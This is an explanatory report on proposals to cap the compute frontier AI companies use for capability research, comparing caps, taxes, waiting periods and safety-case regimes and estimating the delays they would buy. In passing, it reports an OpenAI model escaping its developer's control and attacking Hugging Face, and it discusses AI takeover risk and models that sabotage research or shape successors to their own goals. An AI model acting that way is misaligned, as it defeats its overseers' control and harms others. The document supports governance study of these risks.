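# Binding Caps on the Compute Used for Frontier AI Research: Design, Verification and Prospects

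## What research compute is and why some want to cap it

A research compute cap is a binding limit on how much computing power an AI company may use to make its models more capable. The company could still use the rest of its chips for other work, mainly serving customers. No country has adopted such a cap. The first detailed proposals appeared in 2026. Most come from people who expect AI systems to take over much of the work of building their own successors and want that to happen more slowly. The cap would apply to frontier companies, the few with the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

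### Chips, operations and hours

Compute means the work that AI chips do, and by extension the chips themselves. The main kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Their work is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total number of operations to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed, measured in FLOP per second, then corresponds to the car's speed. Training a large model takes 10²⁵ operations or more, a one followed by 25 zeros.

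Company logs and cloud bills tend to count chip-hours instead. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry's computing power, does this by comparing the chips' rated speeds. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and Amazon's Trainium2 can perform 1,299 trillion, so one Trainium2 counts as 0.66 of an H100. Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as 2.53. A company that runs 1,000 Trainium2s and 1,000 GB200s for a day uses about 76,500 H100-equivalent hours (3,186 H100-equivalents times 24 hours).

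Chips run real workloads well below their theoretical peak speed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that a chip achieves 15 to 35% of its peak in the main phase of training, and less in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from its scored attempts. The same number of chip-hours can therefore produce quite different numbers of operations.

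Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, some 17 times as many as two years earlier. Google DeepMind had perhaps 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier lab 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. These estimates are very uncertain. DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million, because Google does not say how much of its computing power the lab gets.

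### Where a frontier company's compute goes

The final training run, which produces a named model, follows a long series of experiments. Most are smaller training runs that test whether a new algorithm or mix of data helps. Researchers also use existing models to generate data for the next model, by writing practice problems or filtering text. Running a trained model is called inference. Inference is external when it serves customers and internal when the company uses the model itself, for instance as a coding agent for its engineers. Other chips screen customers' requests for misuse, do safety research, or sit idle.

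A research compute cap would limit capability research, which includes experiments, data generation, training, and any internal inference that helps with these.

Companies rarely publish how they divide their compute spending. The best-documented year is 2024, for which Epoch AI used press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute. The research cost was spread over several years, and Epoch took it to mean about $2 billion spent in 2024. Training and research together came to roughly $5 billion for research and development (R&D), nearly three quarters of the total. Epoch estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced over about a year, including GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, cost around $500 million, a tenth of the R&D spending.

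The OpenAI estimate is weak evidence on its own because it covers one company in one year, and the investor documents behind it relied on projections for the last quarter. But Denain and Wu repeated the analysis for two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock-market filings disclosed their R&D compute spending for parts of 2024 and 2025. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Their share of the computing operations actually performed is probably somewhat higher, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a big training run does.

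More recent figures for the broader split between R&D and serving customers differ by company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was divided about equally between the two. R&D's share had fallen, but only because total compute grew faster. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* cites a projected rise in OpenAI's R&D compute spending from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Anthropic devotes a larger share to R&D. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported from the company's stock-market filing that its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with most going to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. Anthropic's spending is rising quickly, and in the third quarter alone it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to You, in *Anthropic’s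 compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

None of these figures separates capability research from safety research, so they slightly overstate the compute used for capability research. Better data may be coming. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how Anthropic allocates its compute, and the company plans to let outside evaluators check such numbers.

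Internal inference is the category most worth tracking. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written to accompany a scenario about runaway AI progress, predicted that leading companies would shift compute from customers to data generation and automated research. OpenAI's split shifted towards customers in 2025, though the forecast runs to the end of 2027.

### Recursive self-improvement

The proposals are motivated by worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of more capable AI systems, which then do the same. AI models already write code and run experiments for their developers. If each generation shortens the development of the next by enough, progress accelerates, and years of improvement might happen in months. Advocates of a cap call this an intelligence explosion, and they fear that people would lose the ability to understand or control the resulting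 systems. Many people doubt that the effect would be so strong, because good ideas may get harder to find, and testing them takes chips and time however clever the researcher is.

Forecasts of the process use a set of milestones:

- **Automated Coder.** An AI good enough that a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher.** An AI that can do the whole job of the best human AI researchers, including deciding which experiments are worth running, faster than they can and cheaply enough to run in many copies.
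- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI.** An AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, well beyond AI research.

The terms come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that is also the main advocate of research compute caps and the source of most estimates of what a cap would achieve. Its forecasts should be read with that in mind, and they change. In April, the project's Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that the length of coding task AI can complete seemed to be doubling every four months or so, rather than the five and a half they had assumed. By August the team's medians ranged from 2027 to 2030, according to the project's proposal *How to pace the US frontier*. For illustration, the proposal assumes that getting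 from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI would take a year and a half if nobody slows down.

If a government wanted to slow this loop, compute would be the easiest input to control. AI progress also depends on talented people, data and algorithms, but these are hard to ration, partly because ideas are hard to track. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that officials can measure compute and that only a small number of companies have enough of it to matter. Compute also comes from a very specific supply chain, which *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* counts as a significant source of leverage for anyone trying to restrain development. Automation strengthens the case for a cap because AI researchers, unlike human ones, run on chips. A limit on research compute would therefore restrict both the automated workforce and its experiments.

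The one-tenth figure matters for choosing which compute to limit, because a cap on the size of any single training run leaves most research spending alone. Such a cap holds back progress that comes from scale but does little to directly limit the experiments that produce better algorithms. For this reason, the blogger felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that restricting R&D compute is the closest thing to a speed brake.

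A cap on research compute would not fully control the pace of progress. The law-journal article on thresholds cites research finding that every nine months, better algorithms improve language models as much as doubling the training budget would. A cap would slow a company's own search for such improvements, but it would still gain some from published research and leaks from rivals. felipecalerof concedes this, and also that a cap might bind only the leading companies while the followers catch up. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, warns against taking any decision to slow down lightly, since more advanced AI could bring economic growth and new cures for disease.

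### From a six-month pause to a research cap

The idea of slowing AI by law or agreement became widely known in 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, "Pause Giant AI Experiments", asked for a six-month halt to the training of anything more capable than GPT-4, but the pause did not happen. Later proposals gave the most weight to the objection that an early six-month pause would only delay the whole course of progress. Chips and algorithms would keep improving in the meantime, and society would get no extra time at the point where AI becomes dangerous.

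Governments then began to write compute thresholds into law. A company whose model crosses such a threshold must report on the model, test it or monitor it, but may carry on training. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first threshold based on training compute, and President Trump later revoked the order. The European Union's AI Act followed in June 2024. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with its own threshold, but the governor vetoed it. Measurements of training compute usually cover only the final run. The EU's rule also counts work such as generating synthetic data, which makes its measure a little closer to research compute.

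Early treaty drafts turned the threshold into a ban. One would have prohibited, worldwide, AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ operations and regulated those above 10²¹. It required a review of the limits at least once a year, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a dangerous system needs. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o, released in 2024, took between 1 and 5 times 10²⁵ operations, at least ten times the proposed ceiling. A later draft, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that restricts dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training.

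In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means deliberately delaying when AI of a given capability arrives. The letter appeared about a week after news that an OpenAI model had escaped the company's control and attacked another firm, Hugging Face. More than 1,200 employees signed within about a day. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reproduces an early count of 546 signatures from Anthropic (about 10% of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 from Google (about 2%). Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. By August it had more than 1,300 signatures, according to IFP.

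The letter asks for preparation that would let governments and companies slow AI development later if they had to. It does not ask them to slow down now, and it does not mention a cap on research compute. thezvi thought this restraint made so many signatures possible. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the letter decent by the standards of 2024, but thought it understated the danger.

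Proposals for the cap itself came both before and after the letter. In June, felipecalerof suggested a yearly limit on each company's R&D compute, with a tax that rises as a company approaches the limit and a separate ceiling on single training runs as a backstop. In August, the AI Futures Project proposed that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, which would leave at most 5% for capability research. The same month, IFP proposed giving companies incentives to move compute and staff into safer work if automated research crossed a threshold of severe risk.

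By November the discussion had turned to how a cap would work. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argued that companies should first report regularly how they use their compute and let independent auditors check the reports. A week later Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to define which work a cap should count. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, combined these ideas in the most detailed proposal so far, with a cap of 15% that they roughly estimate would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their illustrative example, a company before any cap uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 19% to serve customers. They say they are not very confident in any particular detail of the plan, which they published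 quickly because they thought the matter urgent.

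## Choosing what to restrict

A research compute cap is one of several rules that could slow frontier AI. A government could instead limit the size of individual training runs, tax research compute, make companies wait before they use a new model in their own research, or require evidence of safety before a company trains or uses a model. People who favour pacing often don't say which of these they mean. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, and expects policymakers to adopt a flawed version unless someone works out a better one first.

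| Rule | What it limits | What it misses | What auditors must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-run limit | Operations used to train any one model | Experiments and better algorithms | Large runs, including disguised ones |
| Research compute cap | All compute for capability research | Ideas that arrive from outside the company | The purpose of each workload |
| Minimum shares for customers and published safety research | The compute left over for capability research | Capability gains from customer data or safety work | That the customers are real and the safety results are public |
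| Tax on research compute | Research that is not worth the tax | Companies willing to pay | The purpose of each workload |
| Waiting period | Use of the newest models in research | Research by people and older models, on any number of chips | Which model did which work |
| Permission conditional on a safety case | Models that assessors judge too risky | Dangers that assessors overlook | The company's evidence and its safeguards |

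### Training runs or all research

A training-run limit is probably the easiest of these rules to police, because a frontier training run uses a large block of chips for one job. But the experiments that produce better algorithms take up most research compute, and they could continue unrestricted. Lifland warns that the resulting improvements would accumulate unused. A company could apply them all at once when it next got permission to train, and China could steal them in the meantime.

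However, scale and algorithms are not fully separable, because some methods only work on large models, as felipecalerof notes. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, would not have been much use at the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, however many experiments the company had run. A limit on training runs would therefore also hold back some algorithmic work.

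A company that slows down voluntarily also has to choose what to restrict. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that stops its own capability research, either by halting only frontier training runs or by halting small-scale research as well. Irving thinks a single company could draw the boundary fairly easily, since it can define the pause by its existing teams and projects. A law would need one definition that works for companies that organise their work differently.

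The case for restricting all research compute depends on how much that compute contributes to progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year and that AI itself caused 80% of the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this gives AI credit for gains that came from extra chips. When AI helps researchers produce more ideas, the company has good reason to buy more compute to test them. Once Tadepalli accounts for the extra compute, AI's share of the speed-up falls below half. One way to represent this is a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

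(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a company cut the share of its chips used for capability research from 66% to 15%, a factor of 4.4, and kept the same amount of labour, its software progress would run at about half the old speed under this formula. But AI labour also runs on research compute. If a fully automated company had to cut its labour in the same proportion, progress would slow by a factor of 4.4. The exponents are uncertain, but Tadepalli's main conclusion does not depend on this equation.

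### Percentage and absolute caps

A cap can be a share of a company's compute or a fixed amount. The two may start out equal, but they diverge quickly because AI companies keep adding chips.

The example company in Larsen and Dean's proposal uses 66% of its compute for capability research, including the compute that serves customer traffic it later trains on. Suppose this company has 1 million H100-equivalents and its fleet triples every year. A law then cuts capability research either to 15% of the fleet or to a fixed 150,000 H100-equivalents, which is 15% of the fleet on the first day.

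| Time since the cap began | Whole fleet | Research with no cap (66%) | Research under a 15% cap | Research under a fixed cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 million | 660,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 year | 3 million | 1.98 million | 450,000 | 150,000 |
| 1.35 years | 4.4 million | 2.9 million | 660,000 | 150,000 |
| 2 years | 9 million | 5.94 million | 1.35 million | 150,000 |

Under the percentage cap, research compute is back at its old size after about 16 months. If the fleet grows g-fold a year, the general formula for this time is

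ln(66/15) / ln(g) years.

Real fleets have recently grown faster than in the example. OpenAI's grew 17-fold over two years, or about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, research compute would return to its old size in just over a year. Growth may slow. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI expects investors to become more cautious and larger projects to take longer. If fleets only doubled each year, research compute would take 2.1 years to recover.

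A percentage cap still has an effect after this point. Without it, the company would have 4.4 times as much research compute at every date in the table. In effect, the 15% cap sets research compute back by a fixed period (1.35 years in the example) and then lets it grow as fast as before. The delay to AI capabilities could be longer or shorter, since progress also depends on algorithms and labour.

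An absolute cap changes the growth rate itself. An AI system's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the growth rate of the time horizon as proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving one halves the other. In this model, a percentage cap causes a setback, after which growth returns to its old rate, while a fixed absolute cap would eventually stop the time horizon from growing. But the model assumes that AI cannot keep accelerating its own software progress on a fixed stock of chips. Many advocates of a cap fear that it could. If they are right, an absolute cap would do less than the model implies.

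The proposed absolute caps are strict. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests limiting a company's spending on research compute to zero, or to 10% of its total compute spending at the end of 2026. If total spending tripled each year, the 10% allowance would be about 3% of the total after one year and 1% after two. A limit in dollars would allow somewhat more compute as chips became cheaper. felipecalerof would instead count operations across all research activities, including failed runs, because a company can more easily game measures such as spending or chip-hours.

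Percentage caps restrict a growing company less, since it can expand its research as long as it expands everything else faster. Their effect also depends heavily on what counts as the company's compute. Fifteen percent of all the chips Google owns would be a much larger allowance than 15% of those Google DeepMind uses. A possible compromise is an absolute cap that rises at a rate the government chooses. If research compute would otherwise triple each year, a cap that let it grow by 73% a year would halve its growth rate, as defined in the time-horizon model.

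### A cap, a tax and a backstop

felipecalerof's layered design, published in June 2026, combines three of these rules: a hard yearly cap on each company's R&D compute, a rising tax on compute below the cap, and a training-run limit as a backstop. The tax would start only above a threshold, so small developers would pay nothing. The training-run limit would stop a company from using its whole allowance on one giant model. It would also guard against cheating, because one enormous run is harder to pass off as customer traffic than thousands of small experiments.

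The reasoning comes from the economics of pollution. A fixed limit is safer when harm jumps suddenly once an activity passes some level, while a tax works better when harm rises smoothly, because it lets the most valuable activity continue and stops the least valuable. felipecalerof would therefore use the cap for loss of control and catastrophic misuse, and the tax for broader disruption that society needs time to absorb. A separate tax on deployed AI, increasing with its capability, would address job losses.

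A government that sets a cap knows how much research companies will do but not what the limit will cost them. If it sets a tax instead, it knows roughly what companies will pay but has to guess the effect on research. A tax also restrains research less over time, since companies will pay more for research compute as it becomes more productive. felipecalerof sees some merit in this because it releases pressure that would build up under a fixed limit. But the companies most willing to pay may be the ones closest to automating their own research. felipecalerof mentions this only as a caveat, but for anyone worried mainly about recursive self-improvement, it is a serious weakness and a reason to treat the tax as a supplement to the cap.

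Tradable permits, which many countries use for carbon emissions, fit less well. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, but a unit of research compute is probably more dangerous at a frontier company than at a startup.

A company could also earn a higher cap by getting approval for a safety case, which would give it a commercial reason to invest in safety. For ambiguous workloads, felipecalerof proposes counting any compute that the company controls and whose outputs benefit its R&D, including AI services it buys from others. Regulators would have to add up the compute of related firms, or a company could escape the cap by splitting itself in two. felipecalerof leaves open how high the cap should be and how steep the tax should be.

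### Minimum shares

Rather than cap research directly, a government could specify where the rest of the compute must go. This was part of the August 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project, which set out four options, roughly from the simplest to the most demanding:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies stop improving their models, for instance because the law makes them spend all their compute on outside customers.
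- **Minimum shares.** At least 70% of compute serves outside customers and at least 25% goes to safety research that the company publishes.
- **A limit on the models used in research.** Only AI models that finished training at least nine months earlier may help with AI research.
- **A maximum level of risk.** Outside assessors estimate the danger that each company's activities pose, and the government sets a ceiling.

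The project suggested working through the options in order, but choosing either the minimum shares or the model-age limit, not both. It treated the pause as a stopgap. Companies could still prepare for the end of a pause by generating training data, and their engineers could still find cheaper ways to run existing models.

The customer minimum lets companies keep earning revenue while they do less research. But a "customer" could use the model to generate training data and send it back to the company, or the company could train on ordinary customers' conversations. Part of the 70% set aside for customers would then go to research. The project would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on customer data.

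Another problem is that much research improves both safety and capabilities, so a regulator would struggle to separate the two. The safety minimum addresses this by requiring publication, which makes the distinction matter less. A company that used its safety allocation for capability research would pay for all the compute but share the benefits with all its competitors. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published the work.

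However, publishing everything could make the safety research worse, because a company would hesitate to run safety experiments on its best production code if it then had to release the code. The project proposed letting companies withhold some pre-approved material, such as code that reveals how a model is built, and letting auditors grant further exceptions. The project would start with a minimum share of about 5%, low enough that little would go wrong if all of it went into capability research instead, and raise it towards 25% once the arrangement worked. Even so, when the project modelled the full proposal, it assumed that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent directly on them. That would double the 5% that the minimum shares leave for capability research.

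A cap lets the company decide how to use the freed compute. In Larsen and Dean's illustration of a cap of about 20%, most of that compute would earn money, because the share of compute serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, while the share for research that does not advance capabilities rises only from 4% to 11%.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether safety research should instead draw on the compute that serves customers. In Gan's economic model, a regulator tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe, subject to limits on how much service customers lose and how long any capability is delayed. Taking safety compute from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, while taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but makes customers wait longer for better models. Which source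 hurts customers less depends on how much they gain when the company reaches the frontier.

In the baseline version, moving customers' compute into safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. That is within one percentage point of the result from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. If this is right, a minimum for safety research might achieve most of the benefit without a cap, and a 70% minimum for customers would reserve compute that would be better used for safety research. But the model limits in advance how long a regulator may delay any capability, so it is weak evidence about a cap strict enough to cause a long delay. It also assumes that extra compute for safety research lowers risk at a predictable rate, which nobody has yet measured.

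### Waiting periods

A waiting period restricts which models may be used in research without limiting the amount of compute. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives the most detailed version. As a company trains a model, it saves successive versions, called checkpoints. For each checkpoint it might want to use, the company would send an auditor a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the exact numbers that make up the model. The waiting period would start when the auditor received the hash. Until it ended, the company could use that checkpoint internally only for safety testing.

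The wait would begin at 10 days and might rise to 90, since more capable models may have problems that short tests do not reveal. It would apply to a family of models as soon as any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Models below a capability floor would be exempt, and a company that wrongly declared a model exempt would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

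annawang would let the company carry on training the model during the wait. If the wait also blocked further training, companies would have a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing, and better algorithms would accumulate in the meantime.

Other versions differ mainly in the length of the wait. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help improve later ones, and letting an agency extend the wait substantially. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait. In August the AI Futures Project suggested nine months, and in November Westover suggested six. A related rule, which its advocates call a freeze, permanently bars models above a set level of capability from assisting with AI research.

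The wait should not apply only to public release. *Beware delaying public deployment* recommends against holding a model back from the public unless the company also slows its development and internal use. Otherwise, the company could privately use the model to build a stronger one while outsiders did not know what it could do. If the wait applies only to research use, the public may get a model before the company's researchers can use it to build the next one. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage because it gives society longer to respond.

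A waiting period has the most effect when each new model greatly speeds up development of the next. If AI contributes little to research, companies lose little by waiting, so people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be fast could accept the rule without giving up much. The project also values the extra time before an AI system becomes able to sabotage research or shape its successor to suit its own goals. Compared with minimum shares, a waiting period would allow faster progress at lower levels of capability and slow it more at higher ones.

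Its main gap is that people and older models could still run as many experiments as the company had chips for. The rule is also harder to enforce than it sounds, because auditors would have to judge whether a model's work counted as AI research. Exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety work would make the rule easier to game. Lifland adds that auditors would need to catch a company that did its research through the public version of its own model, or through a competitor's model, and brought the results back in-house. They would also have to account for all the company's chips, much as they would under a cap.

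### Permission conditional on a safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to train or use. Under safety-case pacing, a company must convince outside auditors that a model is acceptably safe before deploying it. If the auditors find the argument weak, the company must halt development until it has dealt with their objections.

The AI Futures Project's August proposal quantified this. Several assessors with employee-level access would each estimate the risk that a company's operations posed over a coming period, and the government would combine their estimates using the same weights for every company. As an example, the project supposed that AI development at full speed carried a 75% chance of an irreversible takeover by AI, and that good regulation could reduce this to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. With three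 frontier companies, each would then be allowed a risk of roughly 1% a month. (Three independent risks of 1% a month compound to 40% after about 17 months.) The project acknowledged that this is an enormous risk to permit. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours.

In August the project considered a limit on risk the ideal regime, if regulators could run it well. Most of the extra time from a percentage cap comes at relatively low levels of capability, but slower progress would be worth more later, when the danger is greater and more capable AI can help with safety research. A limit on risk would also reward precautions, such as choosing an algorithm that is ten times less efficient but safer, or no longer using a model that was caught misbehaving. Under a compute cap, neither step would allow a company to do more research.

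By 30 November the project was publishing arguments against relying on safety cases now. Westover gives two main reasons. First, dangerous deployments are only part of the problem. A company with poor security can have its algorithms stolen without ever deploying a dangerous model, and a regime that waits for danger to appear may slow development too late. Second, nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on contestable judgements while companies pressed them for approval. Westover expects that companies would get that approval and carry on much as before.

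Westover argues that real auditors would not be strict enough for the second reason to favour safety cases. A strict auditor would refuse permission if nobody could show that a dangerous model was safe, and development would stop. A compute cap would also attract lobbying, over both its level and the definition of research. But a company that exceeds a numerical limit has broken it whatever the auditor thinks, and an auditor who ignores the breach is easier to catch.

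The project's position has changed less than it may seem from the two dates. The August proposal already listed risk limits last and warned that they needed more preparation and would be vulnerable to incompetence, favouritism and pressure from companies. Westover still wants a science of risk assessment and would like governments eventually to use it in judging how fast AI should advance, so the disagreement is over what to do before that science exists.

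### Conditions or a standing limit

Lifland distinguishes conditional pacing, which slows a company only when it fails some test, from unconditional pacing, which applies the same restriction throughout. A research compute cap is unconditional in its basic form, while the leading alternative from within the AI companies is conditional.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, prefers blocking the internal use of new models to moving compute away from research, and mostly discusses this as part of a regime based on risk assessment. Amodei has moved in a similar direction. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. By the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) had outlined principles for legislation under which, besides the waiting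 period, the government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the model posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei prefers to stop models that reach certain levels of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

Conditions are attractive because they impose a delay only where someone has found a reason for it. Amodei thinks AI could bring great benefits in medicine and in reducing poverty, and that democracies must not let authoritarian states build it first. On that view, a delay that doesn't improve safety is a loss. A cap would hold back careful companies as much as careless ones, and would slow harmless research along with dangerous research.

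Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer one, since the AI Futures Project's model suggests that 60 to 90 days would gain months at most. Lifland also supports giving the government power to block models, despite doubts about how well it would judge them, because the alternative is to trust the companies. Lifland and Amodei disagree more deeply about how much time safety requires. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, but Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower progress, so letting companies proceed until assessors find a problem is the wrong default. Westover adds that there is already enough evidence of danger to act on, including the attack on Hugging Face, and that a company that accepts a burdensome limit now is more believable than one that promises to stop later.

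Both sides have a stake in the answer, since any of these rules would bind Anthropic and the AI Futures Project is defending its own proposal with its own model. But they disagree less about which rule to choose than about the size of the danger. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), Lifland and Romeo Dean judge a percentage cap to be about as good as a waiting period or freeze, or slightly better, and say they may well change their minds. Politics aside, they would combine the cap with a waiting period. The cap would slow research immediately, and the waiting period would matter more as AI took over more of the work. If one proved much easier to get adopted, they would push for that one.

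## How much delay weak and strong limits buy

Estimates of the delay from these limits run from two or three days to about a year. Nearly all come from one forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, which advocates a cap. The results depend heavily on how compute and researchers combine to produce better AI, and there is little data on that.

### Why less compute slows research

AI companies improve their methods largely by trial and error, which takes both chips and researchers. Tadepalli points out that neither is much use alone, because researchers come up with the ideas worth testing and need chips to find out which ones work. A company that lost three quarters of its research chips would still have all its ideas but could test far fewer of them. It would presumably drop the least promising tests first, so its research might slow by less than three quarters.

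Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of input into an amount of output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use one in which the quality of a company's algorithms, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here K is the compute used for experiments, L is research labour (human or automated), and θ is a constant. F combines K and L into an amount of research effort. The exponent φ describes whether improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for the waste when more research happens at once, since researchers duplicate each other's work and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

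The effect of a cap depends mainly on F, especially on how well labour can replace compute. This is usually measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is 0, the two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers, so extra researchers are useless without extra chips. When σ is 1, F is a formula like Greenblatt's, with a fixed exponent on each input. When σ is above 1, either input can largely replace the other.

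Larsen and Dean's example company uses 66% of its compute for capability research before any cap, so a 15% cap would leave it with 23% of its research compute. If compute and labour matter equally and σ = 1, research effort is the square root of compute times labour. With labour unchanged, the company would then work at about 48% of its old speed (√0.23 ≈ 0.48). If labour cannot replace compute at all, it would work at 23% of its old speed.

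The table extends this example. Each entry is the company's research speed under the cap divided by its speed at the same moment without the cap. The calculation gives both inputs equal weight at the start and sets λ to 1.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Labour unchanged | 100 times more labour, which the cap does not touch | All labour automated and cut as much as experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
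| 2.58 (easy to substitute) | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0 (no substitution) | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Today, with research labour mostly human, the value of σ changes the estimated delay by a factor of about two. It would matter much more if AI supplied large amounts of research labour. A rule that rationed only experiments would then be nearly useless if labour replaces compute easily, but very effective if it doesn't.

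A research compute cap avoids much of this uncertainty because it also limits automated researchers. Once they do all the work, the cap cuts both inputs to 0.23 of their old level, and research effort falls to the same fraction whatever the value of σ. Human researchers, whom the cap does not limit, soften the effect for as long as they contribute. The loss would be smaller if λ were well below 1, because much of the forgone research would have been duplicated or badly timed anyway. With λ at 0.5, research would continue at 0.48 of its old speed.

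A cap also slows progress by limiting training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats training compute, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers as separate possible bottlenecks, alongside human labour and data. A company under a cap may discover a better algorithm but lack the chips to train a large model with it.

### The evidence on substitution

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assembled 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, with its headcount, average pay, estimated research compute and the rental price of the chips it was probably using. Over the decade, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by buying much more compute per employee, that would suggest compute and employees are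 good substitutes.

On this measure they are, with σ at 2.58 and a standard error of 0.34. But Whitfill and Wu also tried a version that counts experiments rather than raw compute. Researchers may need an experiment nearly as large as a frontier model to learn much about one, and frontier models have grown so much that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than pay, even as chips got cheaper. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

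Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. Their data on research compute are particularly weak. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. A different constant ratio would not change the estimate of σ, but a ratio that varied over time could. The second regression also controls for training compute, so the same series appears on both sides of the equation. The estimate of σ therefore mostly reflects changes in headcount, which is a good reason to give the near-zero result less weight. Because Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did no research work before 2025, neither estimate measures how well large numbers of automated researchers could make up for missing chips.

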